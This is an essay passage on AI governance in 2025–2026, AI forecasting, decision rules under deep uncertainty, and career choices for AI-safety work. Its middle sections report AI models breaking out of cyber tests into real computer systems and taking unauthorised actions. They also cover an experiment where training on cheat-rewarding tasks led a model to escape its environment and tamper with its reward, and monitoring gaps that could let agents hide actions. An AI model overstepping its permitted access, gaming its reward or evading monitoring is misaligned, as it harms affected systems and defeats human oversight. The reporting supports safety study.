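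State AI laws also set off a struggle over who may regulate AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on the suits against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

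In July 2026 two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred new state duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of them, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would let stronger state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her party had just won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House. A campaigner in 2024 could have predicted that the industry would resist state rules, but hardly anyone could have predicted the path from a veto in Sacramento to a federal bill that might protect the state laws passed after the veto.

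Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a similar but little-known bill in Utah that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a senator, and he plans to bring the bill back.

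People disagree about whether the state laws help. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of an industry group told a panel in December that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most, while Fiefia said that states can try things out for Congress. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when AI systems broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026. It didn't prevent those incidents, but a law about publishing safety plans could hardly have stopped a badly configured test.

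### Two letters and four pauses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did so.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. It says that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to stop.

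By the end of September, both companies had stopped some of their work. Anthropic had also done so in the spring.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic | All changes to the tasks it used for training, for about a month | Flawed tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | Its agents' intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
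| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training tasks for several weeks | Its models had broken into real computer systems during tests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |

Incidents forced the last three, at least in large part. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI names the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind its August decisions. Anthropic told reporters it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These measures were also much smaller than the 2023 signatories had wanted. They lasted weeks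 and were meant to let the same companies carry on more safely.

Earlier work did influence the companies' actions. OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability before it had a model that might reach it. Once it decided in August that Astra might, it began to monitor every use of the model with tools. Without that definition, its managers would have had to argue in the middle of a crisis about what counted as dangerous. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

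Anthropic's case shows the limits of preparation more clearly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring and stopped developing most new features. During the April freeze, it found faults in more than 10% of its training tasks, some of which rewarded cheating while others were impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic did all this before the intrusions became known, so the change came from planning. But Anthropic admits that the effort missed tests of its models, above all those run by outside organisations, which is where the accidents happened.

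Anthropic paused six months after dropping its promise to do so. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this was the second pause by a leading company in a month. Dropping the promise probably made little difference here, because both companies could see that their test environments leaked and could fix them in weeks. A promise to pause matters more when the danger is disputed and the pause could last for years.

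The employees have not yet got what they asked for. In September six companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have controls in place by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures concern what happens inside each company and give nobody a way to slow the whole field.

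### Tests that became intrusions

People who promoted independent testing expected it to reveal dangers before release, and to some extent it has. METR's review gave the public a second opinion on Anthropic's risk report. METR and Redwood Research also examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several weaknesses. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. Tests have also influenced release decisions. Anthropic added its stricter safeguards in 2025 when it could no longer show through testing that a model was harmless.

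But testers can only measure hacking ability in a model that doesn't refuse to hack, so Anthropic gave them versions of its models without the usual safeguards. Somebody had mistakenly left one outside organisation's test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, and in one case the invented target had the same name as a real website. The models got into three real computer systems. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

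Anthropic blames weak security and two faults in the models. The models seem to have explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents, but it admits in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not alerted it to misalignment this severe.

Testers run these exercises thousands of times, which adds to the danger, and the exercises reward persistence. If one run in 10,000 ended in an escape, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one. A setup that looks safe after a hundred trials may therefore still be unsafe at full scale.

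Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed to the summer's incidents, and tested this by training a model on 80 real tasks that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public models, behaved much better. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence about what led to the summer's incidents, because the company chose an extreme set of tasks.

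People had worried for decades that an AI system might escape from its developers, but they had not planned well for one that would leave, during a test meant to make it safer, through a connection somebody forgot to close. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

Even so, the companies involved have not concluded that testing is a mistake. Anthropic has resumed its outside cyber tests under stricter rules. Testers must first have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and without an internet connection, and must stop any run that goes beyond its permitted targets. People agree more about this case than about the others, probably because the harm was visible and limited, and everyone could see how to prevent a repetition. The intrusions also revealed how the models behave. The benefit of knowing this may outweigh the damage, but nobody can say yet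 because it depends on what the companies do with the knowledge.

### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate what AI can do. In 2022, the median specialist in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

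Insiders have made similar mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team did not expect a large speed-up, according to Mowshowitz. If AI accounts for about four fifths of the doubling METR later found at Anthropic, the speed-up from AI is a factor of about 1.8, well above Greenblatt's range.

METR's figure is uncertain, and the low end of its range is the high end of Greenblatt's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR also says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

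These misses went in both directions, so they don't show that forecasters should expect everything sooner. Christiano's safety research took much longer than he had planned, while the products that used it spread faster than almost anyone expected. Someone who had made every predicted date earlier would have been right about mathematics but even more wrong about debate between AI systems. This combination of errors is especially bad for planning, because people expect to have more time than they do and to get more done in it than they will.

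There is much less evidence about forecasts over decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues checked predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move. Both subjects change slowly, and forecasters could draw on a long history of each. Transformative AI does not change slowly and has no long history to draw on, so its forecasters will probably do worse.

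A long record of predictions also takes decades to collect. Someone who predicted in 2016 how AI would change the world by 2046 has to wait another 20 years for a single result.

### What people could predict

The best predictions in these cases were about how organisations with familiar incentives would behave over the next year or two. A manager or a lobbyist could have made them without a theory of superintelligence. Anthropic expected its staff to work harder on a safeguard the company had promised in public, and expected rivals to copy a policy that made them look responsible. METR expected a promise to slow down unilaterally to become hard to keep when competitors didn't do the same.

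People predicted effects less accurately when those effects depended on many groups responding to one another, as with the reaction to ChatGPT and the contest over state laws. Nobody can yet check predictions about the final outcome, because transformative AI has not arrived. Christiano and his critic could agree on exactly how many users, dollars and weeks ChatGPT added and still disagree about whether human feedback made a catastrophe more likely.

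We can learn very little from counting how many of these actions turned out well, because people remember actions with large or surprising effects. For example, if one action in five does harm, and harmful actions are four times as likely to become famous, then half of the famous actions will be harmful. If people instead forget quiet failures, a list of famous cases will make the record look too good.

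State laws show how much a short list can leave out. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. Someone who knows only SB 53 and the RAISE Act sees two successes and misses the roughly one thousand bills that didn't become law, including Fiefia's. The full count still measures only how often bills pass. To find out how often such laws do good, someone would have to judge each of the 131, and people still disagree about the most famous of them.

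The cases also involve some of the same people, so they are not independent. Amodei managed Christiano, and he co-founded and runs Anthropic, which made and dropped the promise. Karnofsky helped to design such promises and later rewrote Anthropic's. One shared mistake, for example about how hard it is to align advanced AI, could turn most of these cases from successes into failures.

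## How to decide when an action might help or harm

People can often predict an action's first effects but seldom know whether it will do good overall, and they still have to choose. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing when the evidence doesn't support a single set of probabilities.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. A researcher can join a careful AI company (X), campaign for a pause in AI development (Y), or improve how companies report accidents (Z). She finds two probability distributions reasonable and has no grounds for choosing between them. Under the first, methods for making AI safe will probably work, and under the second they will probably fail. The table gives each action's expected value.

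| Action | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| X: join the company | 10 | −6 |
| Y: campaign for a pause | −6 | 10 |
| Z: improve accident reports | 1 | 1 |

### Acting on a best guess

Under the most familiar rule, she settles on one set of probabilities anyway and chooses the action with the highest expected value. If she gives the first distribution a weight of *w*, X is worth 10*w* − 6(1 − *w*), or 16*w* − 6, and Y is worth 10 − 16*w*. At *w* = 0.6, X is worth 3.6 and Y 0.4. At *w* = 0.5, both are worth 2. Z is never the best choice, although it is the only action that does no harm under either distribution.

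This rule always gives an answer and uses even a little evidence. Its main fault is that the answer may depend on a number she has made up. If she changes *w* from 0.51 to 0.49, she goes from working for an AI company to campaigning against what it does, yet she has no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

Michael Dickens defends best guesses in an essay listed on *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a page of the effective altruists' discussion site, EA Forum. He points out that everyone faces possibilities they haven't thought of. Someone about to eat a sandwich can't rule out a danger that nobody has imagined, but she eats it anyway. DiGiovanni again answers that she has relevant knowledge and experience. Dickens replies that she has never eaten this particular sandwich, and that she can't use what she knows about sandwiches to judge how much she doesn't know. He thinks evidence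 about the far future is weaker than evidence about the sandwich, but not absent. He may be right, but weaker evidence leaves a wider range of reasonable estimates, and it is unclear whether an action helps or harms only when that range includes both.

Dickens also argues that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians, for example, often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. But mathematicians sometimes find out whether they were right, whereas nobody ever learns all the consequences of an action.

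DiGiovanni and Dickens disagree most directly about small pieces of evidence. Suppose someone has no idea whether an AI pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and an open letter in favour of one grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks she still has no idea. Dickens thinks she has learned something, provided she didn't expect the number to grow that fast. He admits that he has to appeal to intuition to argue that two options can always be compared.

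Another entry, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, offers a pragmatic case for relying on best guesses: if DiGiovanni is right, nobody has a good reason to choose one action over another, so people may as well assume that he is wrong. It acknowledges his reply that honesty and compassion can still guide people. The assumption therefore has a downside when a best guess conflicts with honesty or compassion, for example when a campaigner could win support by exaggerating a danger.

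### Requiring every distribution to agree

Mogensen and DiGiovanni both use a rule called maximality, which ranks one action above another only if the first is better under every distribution. A person may choose any action that no other available action outranks. Under the first distribution, X is best, followed by Z and then Y. Under the second, the order is reversed. Maximality therefore ranks none of the three above another, and the researcher may choose any of them.

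The rule is appealing because she doesn't have to invent a weight. Its main fault is that it permits too much. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a defence of imprecise beliefs, accepts that maximality allows a very wide range of actions when beliefs are severely indeterminate. The paper attributes this to trying to count all consequences impartially, and warns against adjusting one's beliefs just to get a more convenient answer.

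Critics have long argued that someone who can't rank her options can be led into a pointless loss through a series of trades called a money pump. Suppose the researcher has X, and someone offers her Y in exchange. She may accept, since she ranks neither above the other. The person then offers to trade Y for a worse version of X, worth 9 under the first distribution and −7 under the second. She can't rank this against Y either, so she may accept again. She is now one unit worse off under both distributions than if she had refused both offers. Someone who kept to a single best guess would never make both trades.

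Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, answer with a method called "wise choice". Before she starts, the researcher rules out any plan whose outcome is worse than that of another plan she could carry out. Exchanging X for Y, and then Y for the worse version of X, fails this test because she could have kept X. She may keep X, or exchange it for Y and stop. The method requires her to consider options she has already given up, which some decision theorists reject because they think only the future should matter. Kollin and colleagues think this is acceptable because she never has to choose something she ranks below an alternative. The method is a good defence of maximality when she knows which offers are coming, as the paper's examples assume.

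DiGiovanni adds that such arguments show at most that a sensible person chooses as if she had exact probabilities, not that she should choose by writing down probabilities and calculating. A researcher who keeps X behaves just like someone with a *w* above 0.5, even if she has no such number in mind.

### What a coin toss can do

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument that nobody can justifiably rank actions by their total consequences. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it drew 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the bracketing paper. They awarded a first prize of $2,500 and two second prizes of $1,500, but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, which remains open, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because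 DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own work and the other two judges had also written about cluelessness.

Thornley (2026) won for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which gives a way to rank some actions without inventing weights. In the example, the researcher could toss a coin and do X on heads and Y on tails. This is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 under the first distribution, and also 2 under the second. The coin toss beats Z under both distributions, although neither X nor Y does. The same is true of a biased coin, as long as the chance of X is between about 44% and 56%.

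In Thornley's own example, which has higher stakes, one action saves 100 lives if some claim is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Nobody has any idea whether the claim is true. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives in expectation, however likely the claim is, so choosing to save one life for certain seems wrong. If it is wrong, people can sometimes justifiably prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, which DiGiovanni denies.

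According to a known theorem, if an action isn't the best available under any distribution in the set, some random mixture of the others beats it under all of them. (The theorem assumes a limited list of actions and a set that also contains every average of its distributions. Adding the averages of the two distributions here doesn't make Z best under any of them.) Nothing can beat an action under every distribution if that action is the sole best choice under at least one. Thornley concludes that people should avoid actions that are best under no distribution and may choose any that is the sole best under at least one. The researcher may therefore choose X or Y, but not Z.

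Thornley suggests that people choose an action by taking the probabilities they would give if forced to state a number, then maximizing expected value. This is close to acting on a best guess, except that someone following Thornley's rule could use different probabilities for today's decision and tomorrow's, and can claim only that her choice was permissible. Thornley accepted that he may have overstated how close the two approaches are.

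Thornley found it harder than he had expected to identify actions that aren't best under any of a person's distributions. His example was a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. He argued that nobody could come to believe, just by thinking, that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so some mixture must be better than $5. A reader pointed out that the three donations might be equally good, in which case $5 could still be joint best, and Thornley agreed that his test fails. He now asks whether reflection could lead someone to judge an action at least joint best, which he says is much harder to answer. The theorem still holds, but it is less useful in practice. It helps the most clueless people least, because the more their distributions vary, the more actions will be best under at least one of them.

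Clifton also worries that once the coin lands on heads, the researcher has to choose between X and Z, which maximality doesn't rank, so she no longer prefers the plan she committed to. He also thinks that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution yet look terrible under another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views. If Z were an excellent choice by common-sense morality, he thinks the researcher should be allowed to choose it.

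Thornley replied that his rule never requires anyone to toss a coin, since a mixture can't be the sole best choice under any distribution. He accepted that taking other moral views into account may make Z permissible. He also pointed out an odder implication of comparing mixtures. Suppose X is worth 1,000 under the first distribution and −900 under the second, and Y is the reverse. A lottery with a 2% chance of X, a 2% chance of Y and a 96% chance of nothing is worth 2 under both distributions. It therefore beats Z, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

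### Comparing the middle of each range

Vinding (2026), who won one of the second prizes for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that maximality does not count one action as better than another if even a single probability distribution favors the other. Suppose people face a lifetime of torture, and an action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of it to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, but if trivial evidence then rules out the extra nanosecond, the action suddenly becomes better than doing nothing. Vinding thinks it is more plausible that reasons build up gradually, so that one action can be somewhat better justified than another.

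He offers a simple formula as an illustration and says that better ones may exist. When neither action wins under every distribution, take the midpoint of each action's range, subtract one from the other, and divide by the sum of the half-widths (a half-width is the distance from the midpoint to either end). X runs from −6 to 10, so its midpoint is 2 and its half-width is 8. Z is always worth 1, so its half-width is 0. The preference for X over Z is

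(2 − 1) / (8 + 0) = 0.125,

on a scale where 1 is full preference. X and Y have the same midpoint, so the preference between them is zero.

Small improvements now count. If X were worth one unit more under both distributions, the figure would double to 0.25. The formula can also favour charities whose later effects are unclear. If a donation certainly does one unit of good, and its later effects lie anywhere between −*h* and *h*, the preference for donating over doing nothing is 1/*h*. If *h* is a million, that is one millionth. Vinding wants people to back actions in proportion to how well justified they are, and a preference of one millionth seems to justify almost no support. But if any preference above zero is enough, people are again acting on something very like a best guess.

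The rule's main fault is that it depends only on the ends of the range, which are usually the hardest figures to estimate. If X's worst value were −9 instead of −6, its midpoint would fall to 0.5 and the rule would favour Z. DiGiovanni, as a judge, made a similar objection: when he considers everything an action might do, he sees no reason to think the best end of the range is further from zero than the worst. Vinding answers that vague ends make close comparisons unclear but still allow comparisons between strategies that differ greatly, so people could begin by comparing the strategy that looks best with the one that looks worst.

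Another of the judges' objections is that adding the same background to both actions can reverse the verdict. The background might be events in a distant galaxy that neither action affects. Vinding gives an example with four distributions:

| Option | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
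| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding the background changes the better option from A to B, although the difference between them under each distribution stays the same. Vinding replies that people may reasonably care about the range of total outcomes, and that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking. His reply will not satisfy someone who wants to know how much difference her choice makes, since her choice doesn't affect the galaxy.

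### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Many people think a donor should give weight to the child she can save and ignore consequences that nobody can assess. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into a rule they call bracketing.

The choice between bednets and Make-A-Wish shows how bracketing works. In one model, the nets are worth 10 to one child and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% with the wish, but could be anything from 30% to 80% with the nets. The wish therefore has an expected value of 6, while the nets' expected value could be anything from −60 to 15. Maximality can't rank them because the nets could be better or worse than the wish. Bracketing sets future generations aside and compares 10 with 1, so it favours the nets.

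There are two versions of the rule. "Bottom-up" bracketing asks, for each person separately, whether one option is clearly better. It sets aside anyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the gains and losses of the rest. "Top-down" bracketing looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare can be compared, and favours an option if it is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one. The versions disagree in this case, where an event may or may not happen and nobody has any idea how likely it is:

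| Option | Welfare of persons 1, 2 and 3 if it happens | If it doesn't | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Option A is clearly better for person 1. Either option could turn out better for person 2, and likewise for person 3, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and favours A. But B produces 9 more units of total welfare than A whatever happens. Top-down bracketing favours B because it can compare the options for all three people as a group. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

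*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the first version. The essay, the other joint second-prize winner, argues that reasons to help come from individual people. Person 1 can object to B, and the others have no objection to either option, so we should choose A.

The supporting example is an infinite line of people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If each person gained 100 units, everyone would be better off, but the list of welfare levels would stay the same. Someone who looked only at the list would miss the improvement. This is a good reason to keep track of who gains, but it doesn't show that people with unclear prospects should count for nothing.

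One judge pointed out that the answer depends on how people are identified. We can call whoever would get 20 units under B "Twiggy", who is person 3 if the event happens and person 2 if it doesn't. Twiggy gets nothing under A either way, and so has a clear objection to A that is larger than everyone else's objections to B combined. DiGiovanni, by contrast, said the essay had moved him somewhat towards bottom-up bracketing, though he would apply it to moments in people's lives instead of whole lives.

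To apply bracketing, the researcher needs to know who benefits from each option. Suppose Z's one unit goes to people alive now, while X and Y affect only future people. She can't tell whether X is good for future people, so she sets future people aside and prefers Z to X. The coin toss, however, is worth 2 to future people under both distributions, so she prefers it to Z. When she compares the coin toss with X, she has to set future people aside again, and the two tie. She therefore ranks the coin toss above Z and Z above X, yet ranks the coin toss and X as equal.

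Bracketing's main fault is that it can rank options in a circle, because it sets aside the people for whom a comparison is unclear, and these can differ from one comparison to the next. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people and three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. The first person gets 2 from *a*, 1 from *b* and 0 from *c*. The second gets 2, 20 and 10 in one case and 10, 2 and 20 in another, and nobody knows how likely each case is. Bracketing ranks *a* above *b*, and *b* above *c*, because only the first person's comparison is clear. But it ranks *c* above *a*, because the second person gains at least 8 and the first loses only 2.

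Such a circle allows another money pump. Suppose someone holds *a* and is first offered a slightly worse version of it in exchange. If she refuses, she will be offered *b*, and if she refuses that too, *c*. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take *c* over *a* at the last step, so she would take *b* over *c* at the step before. Her first choice is therefore between *b* and the slightly worse version of *a*. She prefers the latter, so she accepts it, although she could have kept *a* by refusing every offer.

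Kollin and colleagues again use wise choice. The chooser first rules out every plan with lower total expected value than another she could carry out, which removes both versions of *a* because *c* beats them. Bracketing then favours *b* over *c*. The pump no longer works, but she ends up with *b* even though bracketing on its own ranks the worse version of *a* above it. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best way to apply bracketing to a series of choices. They suspect it may fail to recommend gathering information when people clearly should, which would be a serious weakness for anyone deciding whether to study AI strategy before acting.

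A reader of *Bracketing cluelessness*, an online post about the proposal, complained that bracketing solves the problem by ignoring it. People can use bracketing to decide what to do, but it gives them no reason to think their choice will make the world better overall.

### Whether bracketing favours near-term causes

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people soon over trying to improve the far future, because an action's near-term effects are usually clearer. They think Greaves and MacAskill are too confident about work on AI risk, because attempts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals may weaken deterrence, research meant to prevent pandemics may help someone build a weapon, and warnings about a danger may give bad actors ideas.

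Even for bednets, the conclusion is less secure than it appears in the model, which treats future generations as a single beneficiary whose interests nobody can assess. DiGiovanni, who helped write the paper, noted as a judge that a donation seems good for some far-future people and bad for others. If those comparisons are clear, we can't use bracketing to set these people aside, and it may still be unclear how their gains and losses add up. He is pessimistic that people will be able to use the best-motivated versions of bracketing to determine what to do.

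Favouring near-term causes also doesn't rule out work on AI, because an AI takeover within the next decade would mostly harm people alive today. At the bednet charity's rate of one life per $4,500, $100 million saves about 22,000 people. Roughly 8 billion people are alive, so an AI safety programme with the same budget would save as many in expectation if it lowered the chance of a takeover that killed everyone by about three in a million. A donor could therefore favour the programme without giving any weight to future generations.

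But under bracketing, even a programme with a large expected benefit has to improve the prospects of living people under every reasonable distribution. In DiGiovanni's model of a safety programme, the change in the chance of takeover ranged from a decrease of two percentage points to an increase of one. That range leaves it unclear whether the programme helps or harms any given person alive today, so bracketing sets all these people aside and favours the bednets.

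The reply therefore works only for AI projects that people can be confident won't end up harming those alive today. It is easier to be confident about this than about the far future, because evidence about a project's near-term harms can arrive within a few years. Some projects may already meet this standard. A network that detects new pathogens early, including any designed with AI, would protect people alive now, and it is hard to see how it would make a pandemic more likely.

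## What follows for one person's choice of work

A researcher may find that no rule ranks joining a careful AI company above campaigning for a pause, but if the company has offered her a job, she still has to accept or decline. Most people make such a choice only a few times, and they usually know more about themselves and the jobs on offer than about how transformative AI will turn out.

### What the four views advise

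The table shows what each view implies for four people: a university student, an official with ten years in a technology ministry, a machine-learning engineer at an ordinary software firm, and a donor who gives away $50,000 a year.

| | Enough is known to act | Understanding comes first | Most questions can wait | Nobody can rank actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Learn a skill that a sound measure needs, such as protecting model weights | Study widely, try some strategy research, and aim for a post with influence | Work on decisions due in the next few years, and learn to check research done by AI | Choose by interest, duty and the people she can clearly help |
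| Official | Draft laws or build up a testing body | Stay, earn credibility, and be ready to act once the direction is clear | Start on what takes years to build, and get the ministry access to good AI tools | Do the job honestly and serve the public |
| Engineer | Work on monitoring or security, or join a campaign for a halt | Run experiments that show how hard alignment is | Make current systems trustworthy enough to help with later research | Refuse work that deceives or injures people, and otherwise choose freely |
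| Donor | Fund measures that look sound | Fund research and training, and save some money | Fund work on urgent questions, and keep some money to pay for AI research later | Give where the benefit is visible, for example to bednets |

The official gets the most consistent advice. On the first three views, she should stay in government and become good at her job, and the fourth gives her no reason to leave. The engineer can follow the advice of the first three by working on monitoring, which may catch dangerous behaviour now, provides evidence about alignment, and makes AI systems safer to rely on later. For the student, the advice from those three views differs little over the next two years, because people who understand both AI systems and at least one institution would be useful on all of them.

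The donor gets the least consistent advice. She can move her money from a campaign to a research institute or a bednet charity without retraining, so her choice depends much more on which view is right.

### Personal fit and the next-best candidate

Personal fit is how well someone would do in a role compared with others who might fill it. As 80,000 Hours points out, the most pressing problem may not be the one on which a particular person can do the most good. Suppose work on AI policy is twice as valuable as work on preventing pandemics when equally able people do it. Someone who would be three times as effective at preventing pandemics as at AI policy would still do more good by preventing pandemics. Her estimate of the two fields' relative value depends on how AI develops, but she can test her relative effectiveness within months by doing a small project in each field and asking experienced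 people to judge it.

Current interest in a type of work is a weaker guide. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who wanted to remain a philosopher but tried policy work and later led the AI policy team at a British think tank. He says she now finds the work very interesting. Her experience is a reason to try a job before ruling it out, though one example can't show how often people become interested in this way.

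A person's contribution also depends on what would happen without her. Suppose she would do 100 units of good in a job and the runner-up would do 90. Elsewhere, she would do 70 and he would do 60. The total is 160 whichever of them gets the job. But if the employer would rather leave the post empty than hire him, her acceptance adds 30 units.

For this reason, jobs that employers struggle to fill are especially valuable. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that many technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had the money to hire. Someone who can manage four junior researchers may therefore make their work possible as well as doing her own.

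### Why a community can spread its bets

A community of 900 people can put 600 on one problem and 300 on another. If the first problem is twice as important and returns are logarithmic, as in Ord's model of a research field, one more person adds the same value to either, so the next recruit should choose by personal fit alone. But if each person asks which problem matters most and ignores what the others are doing, all 900 choose the first.

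80,000 Hours adds that a community that explores several problems learns more and is better prepared to reassign people if its priorities change. One person gains much less from splitting her effort. Someone who divides her week between law and engineering may become good at neither, though she can change fields later or work on one problem and donate to another.

Even the donor has little reason to split her money if she wants the highest expected value. Her $50,000 is too small to make the next dollar much less useful to a large charity, whereas a foundation giving $500 million could easily use up the best opportunities in one area. Splitting her gift does, however, reduce the chance that all of it is wasted.

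### Planning for an early or a late arrival

In an 80,000 Hours interview in May 2026, Todd described three possible futures. Companies may automate AI research within a couple of years, with AGI following in about 2028 to 2030. Bottlenecks may delay this automation until the early 2030s. Or computing power may become too expensive to keep expanding, and progress may stall for decades.

Some people advise everyone to plan for the earliest date transformative AI might arrive, because the world would be least prepared then and each person's work would matter more. Todd replies that a new student can do little by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a recent graduate.

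The right plan therefore depends on the person. Suppose someone can either start work now or train for five years first. If AI arrives before she finishes, the training is useless, and work counts five times as much because so few people would be ready. If training would make the student ten times as effective, she should train unless the chance of an early arrival is above 64%. If it would make the official only one and a half times as effective, she should train only if the chance is below 9%. Both thresholds are too high, because people also learn on the job, but the student's would still be higher than the official's. Todd likewise advises most young people to plan for the middle scenario and established people to concentrate on the short one.

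The choice is less stark when people can retrain quickly. Todd thinks people can move into operations, communications or policy within a couple of months. Qureshi, who interviewed him, summarises the steps: read the essentials, take an introductory course, ask people at target organisations what makes a good candidate, and produce work to show them. That timeline seems plausible for an experienced office manager moving into operations, but less so for many policy jobs, since the people MATS interviewed said that candidates can't learn how government works from reading alone.

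Skills keep their value best if they are hard to automate and make AI more useful. Todd's example is radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI tripled the speed of that part, they could handle about 29% more cases, and hospitals would still need them for the rest. MATS heard that senior engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can judge which research is worth doing. This is a problem for students, because people usually learn such judgement by doing junior work. MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

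How easily someone can reverse a choice matters more when the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. A student can easily change her thesis topic, perhaps to one from 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline*. Taking a year's leave from university is easier to reverse than dropping out. The order of jobs matters too. Governments and independent testers may be wary of hiring someone from an AI company, especially if she still owns its shares. An engineer who might want to work for either an AI company or an independent tester could start with the tester.

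### Acting now or studying first

The action in the earlier example gains 10 units with probability 0.6 and loses 8 with probability 0.4, so acting at once is worth 2.8 units on average. That example assumed a year's study would show for certain whether the action helps, but real studies can give the wrong answer.

Suppose the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. It correctly recommends acting with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and wrongly recommends it with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Someone who follows its advice can expect

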